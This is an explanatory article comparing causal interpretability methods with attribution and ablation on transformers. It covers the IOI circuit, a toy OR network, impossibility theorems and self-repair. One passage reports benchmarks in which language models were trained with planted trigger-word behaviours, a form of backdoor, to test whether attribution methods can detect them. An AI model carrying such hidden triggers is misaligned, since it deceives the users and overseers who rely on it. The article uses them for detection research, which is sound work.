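# Causal interpretability methods for neural networks, compared with attribution and ablation

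## What would count as finding a network's mechanism?

Causal interpretability methods are techniques for working out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A researcher changes some of the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output), lets the rest of the computation run, and measures the effect on the output. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a network's behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this field is needed because people design the training procedure, but the procedure leaves open what the network learns.

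Attribution and ablation are older families of methods with a similar aim. Attribution methods score parts of an input or network without intervening on each one, usually by using gradients, the rates at which the output would change under tiny changes to each number. Ablation replaces a part's activation, typically with zero or an average, to see what the network loses. Whether causal methods improve on these depends on what counts as success, which researchers have not settled. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that, in practice, it is hard to tell an explanation that matches the network's computation from a story people have imposed on it.

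### A transformer as a graph

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates this vector, called the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block.

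An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, takes a weighted average of the stream at those positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a head into a unit that determines where the head attends and a unit that determines what information it carries over. An MLP block works on one position at a time, computing a nonlinear function of the stream there and adding the result back to the stream.

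Heads and MLP blocks only ever add to the stream. Take a model with two layers, and write h₀ for the initial vector, A₁ and A₂ for the summed outputs of each layer's heads, and M₁ and M₂ for the outputs of the MLP blocks. The final vector is then

h₂ = h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂

Barez and colleagues give the general form, which leaves out the normalisation steps. For a fixed input, these steps mostly amount to rescaling. The parts of the sum still depend on one another. M₂ is a function of h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂, so a change to an early head alters what every later part receives. The network can therefore be drawn as a graph in which heads and MLP blocks are the nodes and an edge runs from each node to every later one that receives its output. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters that is often used in this research, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, spread evenly over 12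 layers.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats this graph as a causal graph, in which each node's value is a function of its parents' values. An intervention sets one node to a different value and leaves the other nodes' functions unchanged. The paper does not claim that networks themselves reason causally. A "component" is anything a researcher can intervene on in this way, such as an MLP block, an attention head, a single neuron, or a direction in a hidden vector.

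### A task, a score and a pair of prompts

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object.

A transformer outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a competing answer, here "Mary" minus "John". Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 Small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Its mean probability was only 49%, since other words can also follow "gave an apple to",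 but the logit difference ignores those words. A component that makes every name more likely raises both logits equally and leaves the difference unchanged, so the measure isolates the choice between Mary and John. It therefore leaves out the ability to predict that a name comes next, which is arguably part of the task too.

A single prompt gives a researcher nothing to compare with, so experiments use matched pairs. The clean input is the original prompt. The counterfactual input differs from it in one controlled respect and usually calls for a different answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), whose *MIB* is a benchmark for interpretability methods, build eight counterfactuals for every IOI sentence. Three of their changes, carried over to Mary and John, look like this:

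| Prompt | Change | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to | none (clean input) | Mary |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to | second "John" becomes "Mary" | John |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to | second "John" becomes a new name | no single answer |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to | first two names trade places | Mary |

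Comparing a prompt with its counterfactual isolates only the processing that differs between them. Take a prompt that names Mary once and John twice. If "Mary" replaces the second "John", both prompts contain a repeated name, and the comparison isolates how the network represents which name is repeated. If "Bob" replaces it, the counterfactual has no repeated name, so the comparison also includes any mechanism that detects repetition. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the counterfactual input largely defines the task, and they fix the pairs in advance so that every method is tested on the same ones.

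### Three questions in one

A circuit is a subgraph of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI in GPT-2 Small has 26 heads. They propose that it runs a short algorithm: find the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the name that remains. Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. Other heads play supporting roles, and a few make the correct answer less likely.

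An account like this combines answers to three questions that should be kept separate: which inputs mattered, which components mattered, and what algorithm the components run.

Attribution methods were first used to find which inputs influence a network's output. A saliency map, for example, uses gradients to estimate how sensitive an image classifier's prediction is to each pixel. Barez and colleagues point out that the map can highlight an influential region without showing how the network represents the pixels or uses them from layer to layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) similarly distinguishes older methods, which identify influential input features, from mechanistic methods, which identify causally responsible components. This distinction is now less sharp because researchers also compute gradient scores for internal components.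 On IOI, a perfect input attribution would identify "Mary" and both occurrences of "John", but almost any procedure that solves the task has to use those words, so the attribution would reveal little about which procedure the network uses.

Activation patching addresses the question about components by replacing a component's activation with the value it takes on another input and measuring the change in output. A list of important heads rules out many more algorithms than a list of important words does, but it may still fit more than one. Wang and colleagues describe the task both as picking the name that is not the subject of the last clause and as dropping the repeated name and outputting the other. Both rules give "Mary" on the standard prompt. On "When Mary and John went to the store and John sat down, Mary gave an apple to", the first rule gives "John", but the second gives no answer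 because both names occur twice.

Choosing between such rules requires evidence about what each head does. Wang and colleagues computed what each Name Mover Head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring outputs in over 95% of samples, compared with under 20% for an average head, which is good evidence that these heads copy names. Causal abstraction addresses the question about the algorithm more directly. Researchers match an algorithm's variables to parts of the network, intervene on both, and check whether the effects agree.

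### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what goes together in observed data. Intervention concerns what happens, typically on average, when someone changes a variable. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one particular case if a variable had been different. Evidence at one level does not by itself establish a claim at a higher one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places attribution and probes (small classifiers trained to read a property off activations) at the level of association, and patching and ablation at the level of intervention. Patching head 6 in layer 9, one of the Name Mover Heads, can therefore support the claim that changing this head changes IOI answers on the prompts tested. "On this prompt,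 the model would have failed without the head" is a counterfactual claim. Calling the head *the* IOI mechanism is a stronger claim still, because it implies that no other route exists.

The scheme's placement of gradients is debatable, because a gradient gives the exact effect of an infinitesimally small intervention. Problems arise when someone reads it as the effect of a large one. The terminology is also confusing, because the scheme classes patching in an activation from a "counterfactual input" as an intervention rather than a counterfactual.

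Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, using language models to annotate the claims under human oversight. In 53.5% of the claims that could be scored, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. Typically, a paper described a patching result with a verb such as "encodes" or called it "the circuit". Excluding cases that rest only on conventional phrasing lowers the share to 47%. The study assessed wording, so it does not estimate how many findings are wrong.

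It is unclear how much a counterfactual claim about a network requires beyond an intervention. A counterfactual about a patient requires guesses about hidden facts, but a network leaves much less to guess. In the causal model that *The Hydra Effect* describes, the external inputs determine every internal value, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and observe the answer. Joshi and colleagues maintain that patching alone lacks the structural model a counterfactual needs, but they list as an open question when the two coincide in transformers. Uniqueness seems to be the harder problem, because several circuits may reproduce the same behaviour, and showing that one of them works does not rule out the others, whether the evidence is interventional or counterfactual.

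### Mechanisms known in advance

The cleanest way to test a method is to run it on a network whose mechanism is already known. Researchers create these ground-truth mechanisms by compiling an algorithm into a network's weights or by training the network to implement it. They can then count how many of the true connections a method finds and how many false ones it adds. InterpBench is a collection of small semi-synthetic transformers with known mechanisms. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten of its tasks, with circuits of 72 to 587 edges. Mueller and colleagues trained a model of the same type to perform indirect object identification (IOI) by a known circuit.

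Ordinary trained networks don't come with a known mechanism to check results against, because training rewards correct outputs regardless of how the network computes them. Researchers instead have reference circuits that people worked out through long manual analysis, such as the IOI circuit. Geng and colleagues distinguish these from known mechanisms, and they score each reference circuit alongside other candidates without assuming that it will score best.

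That caution seems right, because researchers found the reference circuits by intervening on components. A benchmark that uses those circuits to grade other intervention methods partly tests whether methods of one family agree. The references are also incomplete. Wang and colleagues confined their analysis to attention heads. In early tests, the model still did the task well when they knocked out any single MLP block after the first, but it could not do the task when they knocked out all of those blocks together. The MLP blocks evidently contribute something to IOI that the 26-head circuit does not explain.

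Testers therefore have to choose between small artificial networks whose mechanism is known for certain and realistic ones whose mechanism is disputed. Even the realistic networks are usually much smaller than the largest current models. The trained models in *MIB* range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, and most other direct comparisons of methods use models of roughly similar size.

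### A toy network with a spare route

Among the 26 heads are some that Wang and colleagues call Backup Name Mover Heads. Normally they do not move the correct name to the output, but they take over when the researchers knock out the regular Name Mover Heads. Spare capacity of this sort makes it hard to say which components mattered, and the difficulty already appears in a network small enough to check by hand. Let the input x be 0 or 1, and let

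a = x

b = x

y = min(1, a + b)

The clean input is x = 1, which gives a = 1, b = 1 and y = 1. The counterfactual input is x = 0, which makes all three values 0. Either a or b alone suffices to produce y = 1, since the sum reaches the cap of 1 as soon as one of them is 1. (The backup heads differ in one respect: they stay mostly idle until something fails, whereas a and b are both active whenever x = 1.)

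In this example, we know the whole mechanism. The network copies its only input, x, into a and b, then outputs y = 1 if at least one copy is 1 (a logical OR). It is harder to say which components matter. A fair answer has to treat a and b alike because they play identical roles, yet the output never needs both. A network that had no b and set y = a would have a different mechanism but the same behaviour, since y equals x for both values of x in either network. Telling the two mechanisms apart therefore requires examining the networks' internals.

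## How do attribution methods assign credit, and how have they done when the answer was known?

Attribution methods divide the credit for an output among the numbers that went into it. Formulas designed for a network's inputs also work for its internal components, because a researcher can treat any layer's activations as the inputs to the rest of the network. In the toy network, the researcher would treat a and b as the inputs of y = min(1, a + b) and ask how much each contributed to y = 1.

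### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient saliency scores input i by the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, where f is the output of interest. For the linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the scores are w₁ and w₂, which fully specify the model. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the input's value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In the linear model, these scores add up to the output.

Both methods fail when the output has stopped responding to small changes. At the clean input, a + b = 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change to a or b doesn't change y. Both derivatives are 0, and so are their products with a = 1 and b = 1. Neither component gets any credit, although y would be 0 if both were removed.

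This problem, called saturation, motivated Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, to compare each input with a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of information (a black image, for instance). Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and accumulates the gradients on the way:

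IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output from baseline to input. This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

For the toy network, take a = b = 0 as the baseline. Along the path, both components equal α, so their sum is 2α. The derivative of y with respect to each component is 1 until α reaches ½, then 0 once the cap applies. Each component therefore scores 0.5, and the scores sum to 1, the full change in y.

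### Shapley values and relevance propagation

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. To compute them for a network, start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all n! orders in which n features can be switched:

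φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ over orders [f(just after switching i) − f(just before)]

In the toy network, whichever component comes first raises y from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each component a Shapley value of 0.5. Shapley values are complete too, but the number of orders grows so fast that methods such as SHAP have to approximate the values. SHAP users also commonly average over a set of reference examples instead of using a single baseline.

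Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input 0.5 because the output rises only once both inputs have changed from the baseline. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

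Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer, giving each neuron a share proportional to its contribution to the next layer. The total stays roughly constant from layer to layer. In the toy network, a and b each supplied 1 of the 2 units in the sum, so each receives half the relevance. Transformers need extra rules, which *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares. One version treats attention weights as constants, so it gives no credit to the computation that determines where a head attends. A newer variant, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the attention weights and the information they carry.

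For the OR, integrated gradients, Shapley values and LRP all give a and b 0.5 each, treating them alike, as a fair answer should. But the scores don't show how the components combine, because integrated gradients and Shapley values also give 0.5 each for an AND, y = max(0, a + b − 1), and for an average, y = (a + b)/2.

For inputs, this insensitivity is partly deliberate. Sundararajan and colleagues require a method to give the same attributions to any two networks that produce the same output on every possible input, even if the networks compute it differently. They count LRP's violation of this requirement as a defect, and it may well be one for someone who wants to know which inputs matter. But a method that meets the requirement cannot distinguish two mechanisms for the same function when it is applied to inputs.

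### Randomised and retrained networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that judging attribution maps by whether they look sensible, as early users often did, can be misleading. In one test, they replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and checked whether the maps changed. In another, they trained a network to over 95% training accuracy on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that stays the same in these tests can't be describing what the network learned.

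Randomising the network's weights changed the plain gradient maps, so that method passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps whatever happened to the weights. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began. The outline remained partly because both methods multiply by the input, so the input's shape appears in the map.

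These checks can rule a method out, but passing them is weak evidence of accuracy, and even a failure depends on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed on these images, along with plain gradients.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the pixels that a method ranks highest carry useful information. Simply deleting them and watching accuracy fall is unreliable, because the network has never seen such damaged images. The researchers therefore replaced the top-ranked pixels with an average colour in both the training and test images, and trained new networks from scratch. If the ranking is good, accuracy should still fall sharply. With 90% of pixels replaced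 in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the results were as follows (the last two methods combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of each image):

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| no pixels replaced | 76.68% |
| at random | 63.53% |
| edge detector | 65.94% |
| gradients | 66.75% |
| integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
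| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41% |

The three basic methods did worse than choosing pixels at random. When the model was not retrained, deleting a random 90% of pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5%, so the older deletion test had mostly measured how much accuracy falls on images unlike those the model was trained on.

It is less clear what the winning methods had found, because retraining produces a different network, which may use information that the original ignored. The test therefore reveals more about where the information is in a dataset than about how a given network uses it. If a researcher removed a from the toy network's data and retrained, the new network could rely on b and do just as well, even though a had contributed to the original's output. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy problem and test several removal levels to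 expose it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the scores partly reflect the structure of the data, independently of the model or the attribution method, and advises against ranking methods by these scores alone.

### Planted answers

Other researchers generate data in which a feature planted in a known part of each input determines the label. They then train a network on the data and check whether the attributions fall on that part. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for building such tests, reasonably assumes that a highly accurate network probably uses the planted feature if that feature is the only information about the label.

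However, the network may use more than the planted part. Suppose that x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is a signal that determines the label and n is unrelated noise. The best model computes x₁ − x₂, which removes the noise, even though x₂ alone reveals nothing about the label. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, and lighting conditions in the background of a photograph could act as one. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) treats the credit that popular methods give such variables as a failure. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) calls this credit a false positive and introduces a method that reduced it on XAI-TRIS, a set of image tasks with planted geometric shapes.

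That standard suits a scientist who wants to learn about the world from a model, but it is wrong for finding the model's mechanism, since a network that computes x₁ − x₂ does use x₂. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, draw this distinction explicitly and test explanations against the model's behaviour. They trained networks on examples with parts missing, so that removing a part would not produce an unfamiliar input, and defined a part's true importance as the drop in output when they removed it.

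On silhouettes of artificial birds, gradients and integrated gradients scored 0.500 and 0.510 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's responses to altered inputs, scored 0.932. The researchers think LIME did better because it first divides the image into regions, which separates bird from background. But LIME came last on a measure of how closely the importance scores matched the true ones, with 0.293 out of 1 against about 0.38 for the gradient methods.

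On tabular data, LIME again scored lowest on this measure, at 0.560, compared with 0.642 for integrated gradients and 0.980 for plain gradients. The test favored plain gradients because it "removed" a feature by lowering it one step out of 100, and the effect of such a small step is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated gradients measured the change from zero, which is a different quantity. The scores therefore mainly reflect how closely what each method computes matches what the test measures.

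*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution methods on small networks written by hand, so their mechanisms were known. Every method did well on weighted sums. On a network that computes a logical OR, the mean squared error was 0.000 for integrated gradients and 0.010 for sampled Shapley values, but 0.352 for KernelSHAP, a common approximation of Shapley values, and 3.287 for gradient times input. When one feature could cancel another, sampled Shapley values did best, with an error of 0.055, compared with 0.175 for integrated gradients. The cancellation pushed the internal gradients to zero, so the gradient-based methods gave neither feature any credit.

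The same benchmark includes a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, that Lee and colleagues trained to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared. They measured the proportion of the attribution that fell on the trigger:

| Method | Proportion on the trigger word |
|---|---|
| replacing one word at a time | 1.000 |
| sampled Shapley values | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.135 |
| integrated gradients | 0.040 |

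Plain ablation of the input scored highest. It works unusually well when there is a single trigger, because no other word can have the same effect as the missing one. Integrated gradients may have done poorly because the points between two words' vectors don't correspond to any word. In a second version of the model, trained to respond less reliably to the trigger, the methods ranked in the same order but none scored above 0.08.

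Attribution has also performed poorly on larger models. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) tested whether SHAP ranked the features that triggered a planted behaviour above the rest. On a scale where 1 means that a relevant feature always came first, SHAP scored 0.42 on each of three GPT models and 0.33 on both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1.

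Attribution gave mixed results when it scored internal features instead of words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested it on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. The test used 100 pairs of texts that differed by a known edit. When the edit inserted something, SHAP and integrated gradients ranked the affected features above others with an AUROC of 0.792 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When it removed something, the scores were between 0.509 and 0.520. Attribution seems to detect some real structure, but a user who didn't already know the correct answer would struggle to tell which of these cases they were in.

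### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

Refining the methods may not fix their poor scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for one common use, refinement within a large family of methods won't help.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions. The theorem does not cover plain gradients or LIME.

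A user of such a method wants to know how the model behaves when one feature moves slightly from its current value, for example whether the output rises or falls. The user has no information about the model except the attribution.

The problem is hard under two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary over a range around its current value, and the baseline puts some weight on values outside the small neighbourhood the user cares about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this second assumption.

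Under these assumptions, no rule for turning attributions into answers is guaranteed to beat guessing. If a rule's lowest success rate is p over all rising models and q over all falling models, then p + q ≤ 1 by the theorem. A coin flip reaches this bound, with p = q = ½.

The reason is easiest to see with one feature, a current value of x = 1 and a baseline of 0. Completeness then forces the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between:

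| Model | Attribution at x = 1 | Behaviour near x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 1 | rising |
| f(x) = min(1, 2x) | 1 | flat |
| f(x) = 3x up to x = ½, then 2 − x | 1 | falling |

The middle row is the toy network, extended to fractional inputs. All three models receive the same score, so the score is not enough to tell them apart. Bilodeau and colleagues show more generally that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model in the class has both. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the model can depend on just one of them near the point of interest.

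A worst-case theorem leaves open the possibility that training produces only well-behaved networks. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

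Despite this result, a gradient answers the question for sufficiently small changes. Extra knowledge about the model can also help, and all these methods work for a linear model. Otherwise, a user can change the feature and rerun the model as often as necessary. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten features, if the output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models whose output changes by more than 1% when the features change by 5%, with no false alarms. The theorem is also less informative about features that are only present or absent, because it needs a range of values.

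*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a separate problem with strongly correlated features. Separately trained models may rank such features differently, and no single ranking can then be faithful to all the models. Averaging over many models gives a stable ranking, but this helps little in mechanistic work because the average may not describe any one network.

### The baseline as part of the question

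Defenders of attribution can accept all of this and reply that the theorem concerns a question the methods were never meant to answer. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that an attribution explains a prediction in contrast to chosen reference inputs, so a user should state the references as part of the question. On this view, the three models in the table above deserve the same score because each model's output went from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the attribution describes that change correctly.

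The choice of reference matters. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) compares several reference distributions and describes each as right for a different question. Averages can also be hard to interpret. SHAP's usual reference is used to explain why the model gave this output rather than its average output, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no possible input that produces that average.

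This reply successfully defends the mathematics, but it rules out much of what people use attributions for. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival. A contrast with a baseline doesn't support that conclusion, because effects in opposite directions can cancel.

In the toy network, the score for component a depends on the baseline. The score is 0.5 if both components are 0 in the baseline, but 0 if a = 0 and b is still 1, because y is already 1 without a. Both scores are correct, so a researcher who wants to know what component a contributes has to decide what value b should have. The researcher faces the same decision when removing component a rather than estimating its contribution.

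## What does removing a component show?

Unlike a gradient, an ablation shows the effect of a large change. But a researcher can't simply take a component out, because later components need some value to compute with. The usual replacements answer different questions:

| Ablation | Replacement | Question | Unnatural state it may create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What if the component wrote nothing? | 0 may be a value the component never takes, and the residual stream may become unusually short |
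| Mean | the component's average over many inputs | What if it wrote the same typical value every time? | no input may produce the average |
| Resample | its value on a random other input | What if it responded to the wrong input? | a real value may contradict what other components compute from the actual input |
| Optimal | a constant trained to do the least damage | How well could the network do without the component's information about the input? | no input may produce the constant |

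Suppose the toy network receives x = 0 and x = 1 equally often, so the average of a is ½. Under mean ablation of a, the input x = 0 gives y = ½ instead of 0. Resampling sets a to 1 half the time, which gives y = 1 on the same input. The replacement values cause these errors, since b still carries all the information about x that the network needs. Zero ablation causes no error here because a is 0 when it is off. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally consider zero an unprincipled replacement value except for units that are 0 when off, such as sparse autoencoder features.

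### Learning the replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, as when a = 1 signals x = 1 on an input where x = 0. To minimise spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant

a* = the value of c that minimises the average of L(M(x, c), M(x)) over the task's inputs

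Here M(x) is the intact network's output, M(x, c) is its output with the component set to c, and L measures the difference between them. No formula gives a*, so researchers start with the component's mean and adjust that value by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed. In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues allow up to 1,000 steps and stop early if the loss on held-out examples no longer improves. In the toy network, the best constant for a is 0, which gives a loss of 0.

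Li and Janson prefer optimal ablation because no other replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage. A random replacement's expected damage is an average over the constants it might pick, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. For the median component on IOI in GPT-2 Small, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the damage measured by the older methods.

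Their conclusion depends on counting only the loss of information about the input as deletion. If a head writes the same useful vector on every IOI prompt, perhaps one that makes names more likely, zero ablation removes that vector, but optimal ablation can put it back. A researcher who wants to credit the head for the vector would count removing the vector as a real loss.

Li and Janson also ranked components using replacements from matched counterfactual prompts. Optimal ablation came closest to that ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation. It is more practical because it doesn't need such prompts, which researchers have to design by hand for each task, and some tasks have no suitable ones.

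### Necessity and sufficiency

Attribution gave a and b 0.5 each whether the network computed an OR, an AND or an average. Zero ablation at x = 1 tells these networks apart:

| Set to 0 | OR: min(1, a + b) | AND: max(0, a + b − 1) | Average: (a + b)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| b | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| a and b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A component is necessary for an output if removing it alone changes that output. It is sufficient, relative to a set of other components, if removing that set and keeping the component leaves the output unchanged. In the OR network, neither a nor b is necessary, but each is sufficient. In the AND network, each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

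Removing components one at a time tests only whether each one is necessary, so it gives a and b in the OR network the same score as a component that does nothing. Mueller traces the problem to the philosopher David Lewis's idea of causal dependence, which says that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. When several causes are each enough to produce an effect, the effect depends on none of them individually.

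Removing components together solves the problem in the toy network, but GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples to test. The result also depends on the values that replace the components' outputs. If a researcher sets both a and b to their mean of ½, their sum is 1, so y stays at 1 when x = 1, as if neither mattered. The replacement changes y only when x = 0, where y also becomes 1.

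To test whether a few components are sufficient for a behavior, a researcher can remove much of the information the model uses and restore only those components' outputs. In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson erased the subject of factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" by replacing it with an optimal constant. Restoring the outputs of attention layers 30 to 34 at the last position recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer. When they used random noise instead of the constant, the best set of five layers recovered only 20.2%.

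Mueller describes another way to miss a cause. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, which saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, a component may affect a later component that matters, even if removing the first one leaves the output unchanged. A previous analysis of Pythia-70M, a small language model, measured effects on the output and found a feature that helps continue numbered lists, but nothing feeding into it. When Mueller measured effects on that feature instead, the analysis revealed earlier features that detect numbers and rising sequences.

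### Self-repair

In self-repair, later components make up for part of what an ablation removes. Wang and colleagues first reported it in the backup heads of the IOI circuit. They suspected it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* reports self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't required.

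The researchers gave this model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. They also measured each layer's direct contribution, which is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. For most prompts and layers, removing the layer lowered this logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. The drop should have been at least that large, and larger if later layers depended on the removed one.

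Two changes in later layers explain the difference. When the researchers removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these changes were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer's direct contribution also predicted the compensation fairly well there, with a linear fit explaining 92% of the variance at layer 23 of 32.

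Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" applied resample ablation to each head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens and ran similar tests on other model families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was only partial. It also varied widely for a single head, from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the head's whole contribution on others.

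Part of this self-repair comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor shrinks and every other contribution grows. Among the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, the divisor shrank on 90.66% under resampling, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair on average.

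Another mechanism is called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few such neurons can have a large effect. For one head in Llama-7B, the strongest of the final layer's 11,008 neurons made up for 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases.

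Nothing in that example switches on in response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is generally true of self-repair. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true, and identified one or two neurons in each that carried about half the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons in steps from their value on one statement to their value on its opposite. If a backup switches on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. But 68 of the 81 later directions they tested changed roughly in a straight line, and 52 of those contributed more as the original signal weakened.

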